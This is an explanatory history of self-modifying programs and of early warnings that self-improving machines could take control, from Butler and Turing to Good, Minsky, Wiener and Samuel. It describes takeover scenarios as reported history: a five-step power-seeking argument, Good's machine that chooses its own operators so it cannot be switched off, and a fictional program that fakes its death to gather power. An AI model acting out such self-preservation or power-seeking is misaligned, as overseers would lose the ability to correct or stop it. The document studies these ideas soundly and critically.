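# Machines that read their own instructions, and the fear that they will take control

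## What does it mean for a machine to read its own instructions?

Recursive self-improvement means that a system improves its own ability to make further improvements, or builds a successor that can. The idea dates from the years when engineers first designed computers that stored programs in the same memory as data, where a program could read and alter instructions, including its own. Some writers argued that a machine with this access would improve itself, then improve its ability to make improvements, and eventually dominate people. Others think at least one step in this argument fails. In this debate, pessimists expect people to lose control of self-improving machines, and optimists expect people to keep it. Both terms are about control rather than capability, so an optimist may still expect the machines to far exceed human ability.

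### Why programs and data came to share a memory

The University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, an electronic computer, for the US Army during the Second World War. People gave it instructions by setting cables and switches by hand for each new job. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann circulated a draft plan for its successor, EDVAC, which would store instructions and numbers in the same memory. Engineers later called this arrangement a stored program.

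*Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) found from documents of the period that the reasons for keeping programs and data in the same memory were mostly practical. ENIAC used 11,000 vacuum tubes for a writable memory of just 200 decimal digits. Presper Eckert, one of its two designers, estimated that its cables, switches and tables held the equivalent of another 7,000 digits. He had since invented a much cheaper memory, which stored pulses as sound waves in tubes of mercury, so he saw no reason to keep programs somewhere else. Sharing the memory also meant that the designer didn't have to guess how much of each kind of storage a user would need. Von Neumann was tentative, writing that it was "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ".

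Instructions have to be written as numbers if a machine is to store them among other numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* reproduces an example that the mathematician Max Newman gave the Royal Society in 1948. The order 11, 13, 27, 4 makes a machine add the numbers in places 11 and 13 and put the sum in place 27 (4 is the code for "add"). The historian George Dyson says in *An Artificially Created Universe* that the stored program ended the distinction between "numbers that mean things and numbers that do things."

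Historians disagree about how far anyone wanted machines to work on their own programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the idea to Alan Turing, whose abstract machine of 1936 already kept its program in memory as symbols. In a London lecture in 1947, Turing proposed that a machine could learn from experience if it were allowed to alter its own instructions. Haigh and colleagues find few references to Turing's theory among the people who built computers in the 1940s, and suspect that later computer scientists gave it this importance in hindsight. The builders' own words support Haigh on the question of motive. John Mauchly, ENIAC's other designer, listed the ability to modify instructions as a basic feature of the new machines in 1947, but he valued it because operators no longer had to write out every variation of an instruction by hand. Turing's lecture does show that the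 more ambitious idea, a machine that learns by changing its own instructions, is as old as the hardware.

### A program that changes itself

Mauchly's point is easiest to see in a small example. The example uses an imaginary machine that does arithmetic in one working register, the accumulator, and stores a number in each memory cell. It reads a three-digit number as an instruction, where the first digit identifies an operation and the other two identify a cell. The program below adds up a list of three numbers.

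| Cell | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 130 | Load the number in cell 30 into the accumulator |
| 01 | 220 | Add the number in cell 20 |
| 02 | 330 | Store the result in cell 30 |
| 03 | 101 | Load the number in cell 01 |
| 04 | 231 | Add the number in cell 31 |
| 05 | 301 | Store the result in cell 01 |
| 06 | 432 | Subtract the number in cell 32 |
| 07 | 500 | If the result is negative, go back to cell 00 |
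| 08 | 000 | Stop |
| 20, 21, 22 | 5, 8, 4 | The list |
| 30 | 0 | The running total |
| 31 | 1 | The number one |
| 32 | 223 | A marker for the end of the list |

The first three instructions add 5 to the total. The instruction in cell 03 then loads the contents of cell 01, which is the ADD instruction itself, and treats it as the number 220. The next two instructions add one and store 221 back in cell 01. When the machine reaches that cell again, 221 means "add the number in cell 21". The subtraction in cell 06 gives 221 − 223 = −2, which is negative, so the machine goes back to the start.

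| | At the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 01 (the ADD instruction) | 220 | 221 | 222 | 223 |
| Cell 30 (the total) | 0 | 5 | 13 | 17 |

On the third pass the subtraction gives zero and the machine stops with the right answer, 17. One ADD instruction has handled the whole list, and the same method would work for a list of a thousand numbers on a machine with a larger memory and longer addresses. Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann described this method in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (1946). They called it "partial substitution", meaning that the machine replaces only the address inside an instruction.

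The imaginary machine does not enforce that restraint. If cell 31 held 100 instead of 1, the program would turn 220 into 320, changing an instruction to add into an instruction to store. Von Neumann had ruled this out in 1945. In his draft, each word of memory had 32 bits, one of which marked the word as an instruction or a piece of data, and when a program stored a number into an instruction word, the machine would overwrite only the address. Haigh (2013) writes in *‘Stored Program Concept’ Considered Harmful* that the draft "specifically forbade unrestricted code modification". Godfrey and Hendry point out in *The Computer as von Neumann Planned It* that one order in the draft could have brought an instruction into the arithmetic unit as if it were a number, but that von Neumann does not appear to have considered using it that way. Later designs dropped the ban on unrestricted modification,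 including the one from von Neumann's own group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

By then the need to change addresses was already shrinking. The draft had relied on changed addresses for three jobs: ending a loop, choosing between two branches, and stepping through a list. Real machines gained special instructions for the first two. For the third, the Manchester Mark I of 1949 pioneered the index register, according to the commemorative citation in *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951*, a page on the engineering history wiki ETHW. An index register is a small separate store whose contents the machine adds to an address when it carries out an instruction. With 0, then 1, then 2 in the register, the instruction 220 fetches from cells 20, 21 and 22 without being changed.

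Anyone who reran the self-modifying version without resetting it would start from 223 and add in whatever was in cell 23. Haigh and colleagues report that index registers and branch instructions made programs smaller, faster, and easier to write and debug. Programmers have for decades regarded code that rewrites itself while running as bad practice, and most high-level languages offer no way to do it. It survives mainly in systems software, since an operating system has to write instructions into memory to load any program.

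### Five abilities that are easy to confuse

The toy program reads one of its own instructions and changes it, and nobody would fear it. People who talk about a machine that "reads its own instructions" tend to conflate several abilities that differ enormously in difficulty. A system may be able to read its own text, copy it, model what the text does, change it, and judge whether a change helps.

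The toy program reads and changes its own instructions, but it has no model of what it does. Its programmer decided in advance what it would change and why. Suppose something altered cell 31 from 1 to 2. The ADD instruction would go from 220 to 222 to 224, the machine would stop after two passes instead of three, and the total would be 9. The program would be faster but would no longer serve its purpose, which is not recorded anywhere in memory. To judge its own changes, a program would need to get a measure of success from somewhere, and a bad measure would lead it to make bad changes without any error appearing.

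Modelling is also hard. A self-model is a description of how the system works that the system can use to predict what would happen if a given part were different. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, linked self-improvement to this kind of model in the 1960s. Access to its own instructions gives a machine only the raw material for such a model.

Copying, by contrast, costs almost nothing. On a stored-program machine a program can load its own cells one after another and write them elsewhere. It can even manage without looking at its memory. The following line, in the programming language Python, prints itself exactly:

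`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The text between the outer quotation marks is a template for the whole line, with a gap in it. The last part of the line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. So the program uses the same string as both the template and the text that fills the gap, without opening a file or inspecting anything.

The logician Stephen Kleene had proved the general fact behind this in 1938, before electronic computers existed. His recursion theorem, in plain words: whatever a program can do with the text of some program handed to it, another program can do with its own text, without anyone handing it over. More exactly, let F be any computable procedure that takes a program text and an ordinary input. Then there is a program E such that, for every input x,

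E(x) = F(E, x),

where both sides run forever in the same cases.

To prove this, let *fill*(p, q) be the text of a program that runs p with q fixed as its first input. A computer can produce this text mechanically. Now let G be the program that takes p and x and computes F(*fill*(p, p), x), and let E be *fill*(G, G). Running E on x means running G on G and x, which computes F(*fill*(G, G), x), or F(E, x). If F prints its first input, E is a self-printing program. If F counts the letters in its first input, E counts its own letters. F could also alter a line of the text and run the altered version, in which case E rewrites itself. In every case the programmer had to supply F, and any intelligence would have to be in F.

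### Why the full text does not settle what a program will do

A program cannot, in general, foresee its own behaviour, even with a perfect copy of itself. The recursion theorem gives the quickest way to see why.

Suppose someone wrote a program P that could take any program, together with its input, and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether that program would stop or run forever. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program D that obtains its own text and runs P on it. If P's output is "it stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the output is "it runs forever", D stops. Either way P is wrong about D, so no such P can exist. P fails even though it has the complete text of D, because D also has access to that text and can use it to do the opposite of what P predicts. This is the halting problem, whose unsolvability goes back to Turing's work of 1936.

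Some readers have concluded that people can do what machines cannot. Adam Reed, then a graduate student in mathematical psychology, argued this in the 1970s in the libertarian magazine Reason (Reason's *An Obituary for Machines of Loving Grace*). He started with a program A, meant to determine whether a given program will reach an answer when it is fed its own description. He altered a copy of A so that every route to "yes" sent it back to the beginning, and proved that A could never answer the question about this copy. Reed wrote that a human reader can see that the copy will never answer, so people are not deterministic. But the reader reaches that conclusion by assuming that A makes no mistakes, and a second program built on the same assumption could print the same answer. Reed also needed to show that people can answer the question for every program, which he did not do. An engineer who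 relies on any fixed procedure to predict what a machine will do faces the same limit as the machine.

This limit is also narrower than it may sound. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many particular programs are still quite predictable, such as the toy program, which anyone can check stops after three passes. One can also always answer a question about a program's next thousand steps by running a copy for a thousand steps.

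Rice's theorem, published by the mathematician Henry Rice in 1953, is more relevant to self-improvement. It extends the halting problem result to every question about what a program computes, except trivial ones whose answer is the same for all programs. "Does this new version give the right output for every input?" is such a question, so no checker can answer it for all possible revisions. Human programmers face the same limit and still improve programs, by testing them on samples and by proving things about special cases where proof is feasible. The halting problem is therefore no bar to self-improvement, but together with Rice's theorem it is a fair objection to any promise of a universal test that every future version of a machine will behave.

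### Code and weights

Instructions determined everything the machines of the 1940s did. A modern AI system such as a chatbot has two kinds of instructions, and reading one is very different from reading the other.

One kind is ordinary code. Some of it runs the system's neural network by turning text into numbers, doing many multiplications and additions, and turning the result back into text. Other code turns the network into an agent that can take actions. This code, which engineers call a scaffold, includes the prompts the network receives, the tools it can call, and the rules about when to try again. People wrote most of these files for other people to read, or had a model write them in the same style, with names and comments that say what each part is for. An agent with access to the files can read and edit them like any other program.

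The other kind is the weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody writes them. An automatic procedure called training repeatedly measures the network's errors on examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them. The code that runs the network can be short, and it would still run with random weights, but the output would be gibberish. Nearly everything that enables a model to translate Greek or find a bug is in the weights.

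A program can also literally read a network's weights, since they are data in a file. But 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, fill 200 gigabytes, and a model that could take in a million symbols of text at a time could read at most one hundred-thousandth of its own weights at once. The larger obstacle is that no list gives the meaning of a single weight, the way the list of operation codes gave the meaning of the number in cell 01 of the toy machine. A weight's effect depends on billions of others, and researchers who try to work out which groups of weights do what have explained only fragments.

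A running model uses its weights without reading them. The toy machine likewise carried out instruction 220 on its first pass, before it had loaded 220 as a number, so carrying out the instruction and reading it were separate events. A model's weights produce its answers but do not appear in the text it receives, just as a person does not see the cells of their own brain. Whether models have nonetheless picked up some knowledge of their own workings has to be tested by experiment.

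A program can overwrite any of a network's weights or train it further, and training reliably improves the network on whatever the examples measure. But usually no one can find the number responsible for some habit and correct it, as a programmer would correct a line of code. So a system might have all five abilities to some degree for its scaffold, but only four for its weights, the part of itself that matters most. It could read the weights, copy them, change them crudely, and judge a new set by testing it, as its makers do, but it would lack a model of what the weights do.

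### From self-reading to domination in five steps

The argument that alarms pessimists needs far more than a program with access to its own text. Written out, it has five steps.

1. Self-access: a machine can get at its own instructions and change them.
2. Improvement: it can find changes that make it better at its work, including the work of finding further changes.
3. Acceleration: each improvement makes the next one quicker to find, so that progress speeds up until machines far exceed human ability. This is what writers mean by an intelligence explosion.
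4. Power-seeking: a machine that capable would go after resources, continued operation and freedom from interference, because these help with almost any aim it might have. The usual name for such things is instrumental goals.
5. Success: it would get them in spite of human resistance, and build a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else, which the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage.

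An optimist can reject any one of these claims. Someone might deny self-access in practice, because developers can keep a model away from its own weights. Others grant the access but doubt that a system can tell good changes from bad ones without people, or expect each gain to be harder to find than the last. An optimist can also accept an intelligence explosion and still believe that a machine's aims depend on how people build it, or that people who control the electricity, the chips and other AI systems would win any contest.

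The argument needs all five steps, so its probability is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. Someone who gives every step a 90 per cent chance should give the whole argument 59 per cent. If the same person lowers acceleration alone to 10 per cent, the total falls below 7 per cent. Pessimists can reasonably reply that this figure covers only one route. Engineers can build a more capable successor without the machine touching its own code, and a system that improves slowly, or has stopped improving, could still seek power. An optimist who rules out an explosion by rejecting acceleration still has to address power-seeking.

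## Who first warned that such machines might take control?

The best-known early warning came from the English writer Samuel Butler in June 1863, before there were computers, and was about machines that could not read anything. Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand and had recently read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, published under the name Cellarius in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, he predicted that people would one day find themselves "the inferior race".

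Butler thought that makers did for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants, by keeping and refining the ones that proved useful. No machine in the letter designs or understands itself. People even reproduce the machines, though Butler thought this might change, since people had an interest in machines that could breed. His future machines have no ambition. They would gain control because more people every day spent their lives tending them. They would probably treat people well, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would still need someone to feed and repair them. Butler nevertheless ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He added that if readers thought such a war impossible, this proved their servitude had already begun.

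Butler rewrote the letter several times, and it grew into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people have destroyed their machines. In *The Book of the Machines*, the first of those chapters, the scholar whose treatise persuaded them fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which [machines] are becoming something very different", rather than any existing machine. He wants people to destroy advanced machines while they still can, and he doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense. Taylor and Dorin note in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* that this is much darker than the letter. Butler now described machines as parasites that evolve by exploiting people's preference for material over spiritual interests.

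It is hard to tell how much of this Butler believed. Two years after the letter, he argued in the same newspaper that machines are extensions of the human body rather than rivals to it. In his preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he denied that he had been laughing at Darwin and called the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name. But his argument from dependence holds even if he was joking, because a society that cannot feed itself without its machines is not free to switch them off, whether or not they can think.

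### Machines that design machines

Butler's machines improve only as fast as people improve them. Taylor and Dorin recount how later writers gradually removed this dependence on people. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described to a Cambridge debating club an imaginary machine that learns from experience and builds others like itself. The copies would vary slightly, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would tend to run longest. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots do most of the work in the factory that makes robots, but they do not have the formula for the living material in their own bodies. They revolt, and the people trapped in the factory realise that the written formula is all they have left to bargain with. The play thus showed people and machines fighting over the machines' own instructions before anyone had built a stored-program computer.

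Machines that design their own successors appeared in American pulp magazines soon afterwards. S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929) treats a takeover by such machines as the inevitable next stage of evolution. In John W. Campbell's gentler story "The Machine" (1935), the inhabitants of a distant planet build a thinking machine and have it make better versions of itself. The final version looks after them so well that they become stupid and helpless, and it leaves the planet so that they can learn to live without it. The story describes full recursive self-improvement, though as fiction it did not have to explain how that would work.

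In lectures of 1948 and 1949, John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. This had been in doubt because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and it seemed natural to suppose that complexity would fall with each generation. His imaginary machine has a constructor that builds whatever a coded description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs the other two in turn. When the machine is given a description of itself, the constructor follows it as a set of instructions and builds a second machine. The copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can now do the same. The description serves both as instructions and as data, like the string in the line of Python that prints itself.

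Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes von Neumann's conclusion that automata below a "critical size" can only build simpler automata, but that above it the process "can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist, took up the proposal in 1952 and added that such a machine, since it could learn, could also make others better adapted to their surroundings. He presented the idea as fascinating rather than threatening.

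Von Neumann removed an objection to self-improvement without showing how it would happen, so his construction proves less than the word "explosive" suggests. A machine that copies its own description produces another that is equally capable. To produce a more capable one, it needs a better description, which someone or something has to supply. Von Neumann's example of a change was an accidental alteration of the description, like a mutation in biology.

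John von Neumann did not warn of a takeover. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam remembered a conversation with him about technology approaching a "singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Vernor Vinge, who later made the term famous, concluded in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary technical progress rather than superhuman minds.

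### Turing's schoolmaster

Alan Turing said in a talk for BBC radio that he expected machines to take control. By then he had been thinking for several years about machines that change their own programs. He proposed the idea in a 1947 London lecture, where he also predicted that the "masters" who planned the machine's instructions would lose by it, because the machine could take over any technique once that technique became routine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wrote that a machine could help to write its own programs and predict the effect of changes to its own structure. It could also observe the results of its behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose better. He expected all this in the near future. By 1950 Turing had described changing, modelling and judging, the three most important of the five abilities that the phrase "reads its own instructions"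 tends to blur together.

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), the text of the radio talk, sketches how such a machine might learn. The machine keeps a chronological list of everything said to it, everything it has said, and every move it has made in games such as chess. When it has to choose, it uses indexes to find similar past situations, then looks up what it did and whether the outcome was good. A schoolmaster, who must not know its inner workings in detail, trains it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. If past cases conflict, the machine at first follows a crude rule, such as going with the majority.

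As the machine's education advanced, its memory would come to include important parts of its own configuration at each moment, so that "it would begin to remember what its thoughts had been". Later, it would probably investigate its rule for choosing and arrive at a better one. This change matters more than the memory, because the machine uses the rule to turn experience into better choices, and a better rule would improve how it learns. However, Turing did not rely much on this, because he thought the crude rules would work reasonably well. Self-revision is therefore a late refinement, and most of the progress comes from ordinary lessons.

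At the end of the talk, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that such machines were possible and considered the consequences. They would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, as in *Erewhon*. He had given reasons why the machines would become cleverer than people, but none why they would use their cleverness to rule. He also did not explain how the schoolmaster, who holds the keys for pleasure and pain from the start, would lose them.

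Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant the passage about machines taking control. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers, dismissed it in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads it as gentle, partly serious mockery of people who panic about machines. Others read it as satire of intellectuals, the people with most to lose from a clever machine. The talk supports this reading well, because just before the passage Turing predicted that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, then assured them that they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines.

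Turing probably believed his forecast, since he repeated it for several years in lectures, papers and broadcasts, although the talk is full of jokes and its appeal to a satirical novel as an authority is probably one of them. He had written about machines as intellectual rivals in 1948 and 1950. In another BBC broadcast that year, he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that it could properly cause anxiety. He considered whether people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that people would feel greatly humbled even so. He seems to have joked about the outcome because he found it more amusing than frightening.

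### Good's explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, developed these hints into an argument over some fifteen years. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, suggested that a machine would probably go from being people's intellectual inferior to being their superior once it "could do its own programming". Taken literally, this threshold was too low. Within a few years, programs called compilers were translating formulas into machine instructions, which programmers had previously done by hand, but compilers were not intellectually superior to people. Good's threshold makes sense only if the machine also works out which programs are worth writing.

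The explosion arrived eight years later. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, imagined people putting a good enough machine to work on the design of a better one, after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he wrote, was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". (The mathematician Norbert Wiener issued a warning of his own about learning machines at about this time, and Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that played draughts, rejected it.)

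In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described more specific steps. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, they could probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would then educate this machine, "teach it its own construction", and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one. Self-knowledge matters in this version because the machine's own plans are the starting point for the next design. Good expected science to advance far faster than it ever had, and guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

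The argument depends heavily on the claim that a machine with Newton's intelligence would cost only slightly more than one with a baby's. If exceeding the ordinary human level adds so little to the cost, a machine that reaches that level will soon pass it. Good acknowledged in a note that brains above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, just as businesses and countries can grow too large. He preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer, and thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he had no evidence from machines either way.

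Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Pessimists would now say this makes things worse, because the machine would become more powerful and still be selfish. Good was more cheerful. He wanted the United Nations to control a single machine, to avoid conflict between several, and predicted that if an American and a Russian machine met at a summit, they would decide to merge.

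People usually quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

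The first inference follows from the definition, but the second is unsound. A machine could be better than any engineer at designing machines and still find each improvement harder than the last, so progress might slow down or level off. The argument also starts with a machine already far beyond human ability, which leaves open how to build the first one. By then, Good had dropped the idea of teaching the machine about its own construction. A machine does not need to have read its own plans to design better machines, although they would presumably help.

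Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is nearly circular, since people could trust such advice only from a machine that was already docile. James Barrat, in an extract from his book *Our Final Invention* on Gizmodo, points out that people who quote the passage often leave out both the condition and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1965 Good evidently feared not having the machine more than he feared the machine.

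In 1970, as Muehlhauser records, Good explained why people might not be able to switch the power off, the remedy Turing had mentioned in his broadcast. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. In an autobiographical note of 1998, reported in Barrat's book, he suspected that the word "survival" in his famous opening should be "extinction". By then he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent a takeover.

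### Minsky's two requirements

After Good asked what would follow if a machine could design a better one, Marvin Minsky asked what a program would need to improve itself. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the central passage of his article. The program would need "at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process" and some ability to recognise an improvement. With a model of its own workings, it could apply its usual problem-solving methods to improving itself. Minsky saw no inherent reason why a machine could not do this, but he admitted that the programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves.

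This was an advance on Good, because an engineer can test a program for both abilities. A program with a good model of itself but no measure of success could work out how to change itself, but would have no way to choose which changes to keep. If it had the measure but not the model, it would have to try changes blindly, which is roughly how evolution works.

Minsky wrote that once programs could really improve themselves, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He left open whether people could keep some control over the machines, and even whether they would want to. He thought the presence of superior beings would completely change human activities and aspirations either way. It is hard to say whether he dreaded this or looked forward to it.

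According to Muehlhauser, a writer named Cade described a different route to machine rule that same year. Cade expected governments to use superhuman machines for major national policy decisions. A government that restricted the information its machine received would get worse decisions, while one that did not would in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgement. A nation led by such a machine would dominate the others, so they would all have to follow. As in Butler's story, people give up control by their own choices, and the machine needs neither ambition nor the ability to improve itself.

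### What each author argued and what he assumed

The table compares these authors on the five steps. "Assumed" means that an author relied on a step, or called it certain, without giving a reason for it.

| | Self-access | Improvement | Acceleration | Power-seeking | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 and 1872 | Absent | Argued: people select useful machines | Argued, from past progress | Absent: the machines of 1863 have no ambition | Argued: people become dependent |
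| Von Neumann and McCulloch, 1948 to 1952 | Argued: a machine can carry its own description | Argued, but only as a possibility | Assumed | Absent | Absent |
| Turing, 1951 | Argued: memory can include the machine's configuration | Argued: the machine learns and revises its rules | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Good, 1962 and 1965 | Assumed in 1962, unnecessary in 1965 | Argued, from a definition in 1965 | Assumed | Mentioned as selfishness | Left open |
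| Minsky, 1966 | Argued: a program needs a model of itself | Argued: two requirements | Assumed | Absent | Left open |

The acceleration column is the weakest. Everyone from von Neumann to Minsky described a threshold beyond which progress would be very fast, but none of them showed why it would be. Only Butler offered evidence, which was that machines had advanced far more quickly than animals and plants. But people had made all those improvements, so his evidence could not show what would happen when machines took over the work.

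Power-seeking received even less attention. Turing did not discuss it, although his conclusion depends on it. Good's machine of 1970 tries hard to stay switched on, but Good did not explain why it would. Marshall came closest to giving a reason, arguing that machines which happen to be good at getting fuel will outlast the others, whatever their makers intended. Hardly anyone could have known of this argument, because Marshall's paper was not published until 1994. On Muehlhauser's timeline, the first machine to pursue survival and more resources as steps towards other goals appears in a novel, Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), about a self-improving program that fakes its own death to gather power in secret.

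## Can a machine go beyond what its programmers put into it?

Many people found it reassuring to think that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, so a machine must always remain under its makers' control. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected this idea in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science* in May 1960. Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, defended it in the same journal that September. Over the next few years, both men supported their case by citing a checkers (draughts) program that Samuel had written and that had learned to beat him.

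### How the checkers program learned

Burck (1964) wrote in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* that a game of checkers offers about 10⁴⁰ choices. No computer could examine them all, so Samuel had his program look some moves ahead and estimate how good each resulting position was. He also gave it two routines for learning from experience. One stored past positions and how they had turned out, and the other improved the estimates.

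Wiener explained how such estimates work in *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book he finished in 1963. The program scores a position on several features, such as command of the board, freedom to move and number of pieces. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results, and picks the move with the highest total. Wiener suggested weights of 9, 4 and 4, or 10, 3 and 2. The table applies both sets to two invented moves.

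| Move | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Total with 9, 4, 4 | Total with 10, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 31 | 33 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 25 |

The first weights make the program play B, and the second make it play A. If the weights never change, an opponent who finds a winning trick can keep using it. A learning program revises them. In Wiener's description, it goes back over finished games and looks for weights that would have given high scores to the positions that led to wins. Samuel's program could also learn during a game. It compared its immediate estimate of a position with the estimate it reached by looking further ahead, then adjusted the weights to shrink the difference. Samuel kept one weight fixed, the one for having more pieces than the opponent, so that the others could not drift away from winning play.

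After 10 to 20 hours of play, the program could beat its author. Wiener admitted that Samuel was no expert, and that with some instruction and practice he managed to win again. (Burck, writing in 1964, had the program beating him consistently.)

Wiener argued that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he would easily have beaten it. This doesn't quite follow, because Samuel could have known every rule the program used and still lost by being too slow at the arithmetic. His own explanation was more or less the same. According to Burck, he attributed the program's success to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it complete in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. But this explanation supports the main argument of Wiener's article, because if a person needs years to retrace a few seconds of the machine's work, nobody can check that work before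 the machine acts on it.

### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener conceded that people might eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but worried that they would do so only after the machine had finished. They could still criticise the machine in theory, but too late to be of use, like a driver who sees a wall too late to avoid it. This could happen with a machine that was faster than people but no more intelligent.

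Turing had considered turning off the power at strategic moments, but a working off switch is not enough if people don't know when those moments are. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because his body sends him no information about its position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

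Learning makes matters worse, because it adds levels to what Wiener called "the programming of programming". At the lowest level, a machine plays by fixed weights. One level up, a machine examines the record of past games and changes the weights. Above that, a player must decide how much of the record still matters, since old games can mislead once opponents change their style. Each level needs a longer record than the one below. Wiener compared the levels to Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of classes, classes of classes, and so on, and thought it futile to look for a policy that was best at every level at once.

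Engineers in 1960 were only beginning to build machines that revise their own policy. Wiener saw no specific limit to how many levels of revision they could add, though he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. Each added level takes the designer further from the machine's decisions. Samuel chose the features his program used but not most of their weights. A machine that kept adding levels would be improving itself recursively, but Wiener, unlike Good, did not claim that the process would accelerate.

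Wiener's other argument was an analogy with slavery. A slaveholder wants a slave to be intelligent enough to be useful, but also subservient, and no slave can be completely both. Wiener supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. He wrote that as machines operated at higher levels, the takeover Butler had foreseen would come nearer.

The analogy to a Greek slave is weaker than the argument from speed. The slave had his own wishes before anyone enslaved him, which is why his intelligence threatened his master. If a machine has only the wishes its makers gave it, more intelligence might simply make it a better servant.

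### Samuel's replies

Samuel denied that machines had any such wishes. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints parts of his reply of September 1960, in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified. Apart from occasional malfunctions, he held, a machine produces nothing that was not put into it. Samuel wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too. Two years later Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

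By 1964 Samuel accepted much of what Good and Minsky expected of machines. According to Burck, Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, modify the way they modified them, and so on, which is very close to Wiener's hierarchy. One machine would program another, or even design and build a more powerful one. Samuel still saw no danger in this, because he believed machines could do none of it until people had shown them how, and people would first have to understand the matter better themselves. He thought teaching intelligence to a machine took a higher order of understanding than merely having that intelligence, so the teacher would always be superior to the machine.

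Fortune put Samuel near the centre of the field. It used the heading "The optimistic extremists" for people such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who expected a program to do practically everything a human brain can do, and it counted Minsky among the optimists. Fortune was describing optimism about what machines could do, but this report uses "optimist" in a sense that concerns control, and Samuel is an optimist in that sense.

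Samuel allowed one apparent exception. A machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, and some researchers were already building small networks modelled on nerve cells. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, for example, learned to recognise letters by strengthening connections that had produced correct answers. But Samuel thought that people knew far too little about the brain's wiring to copy it. He thought success was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

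Burck also estimated that a copy of the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. By the article's own figures, this is roughly a hundred million times too high. Ten billion cells with 100 connections each would cost about $10.5 billion.

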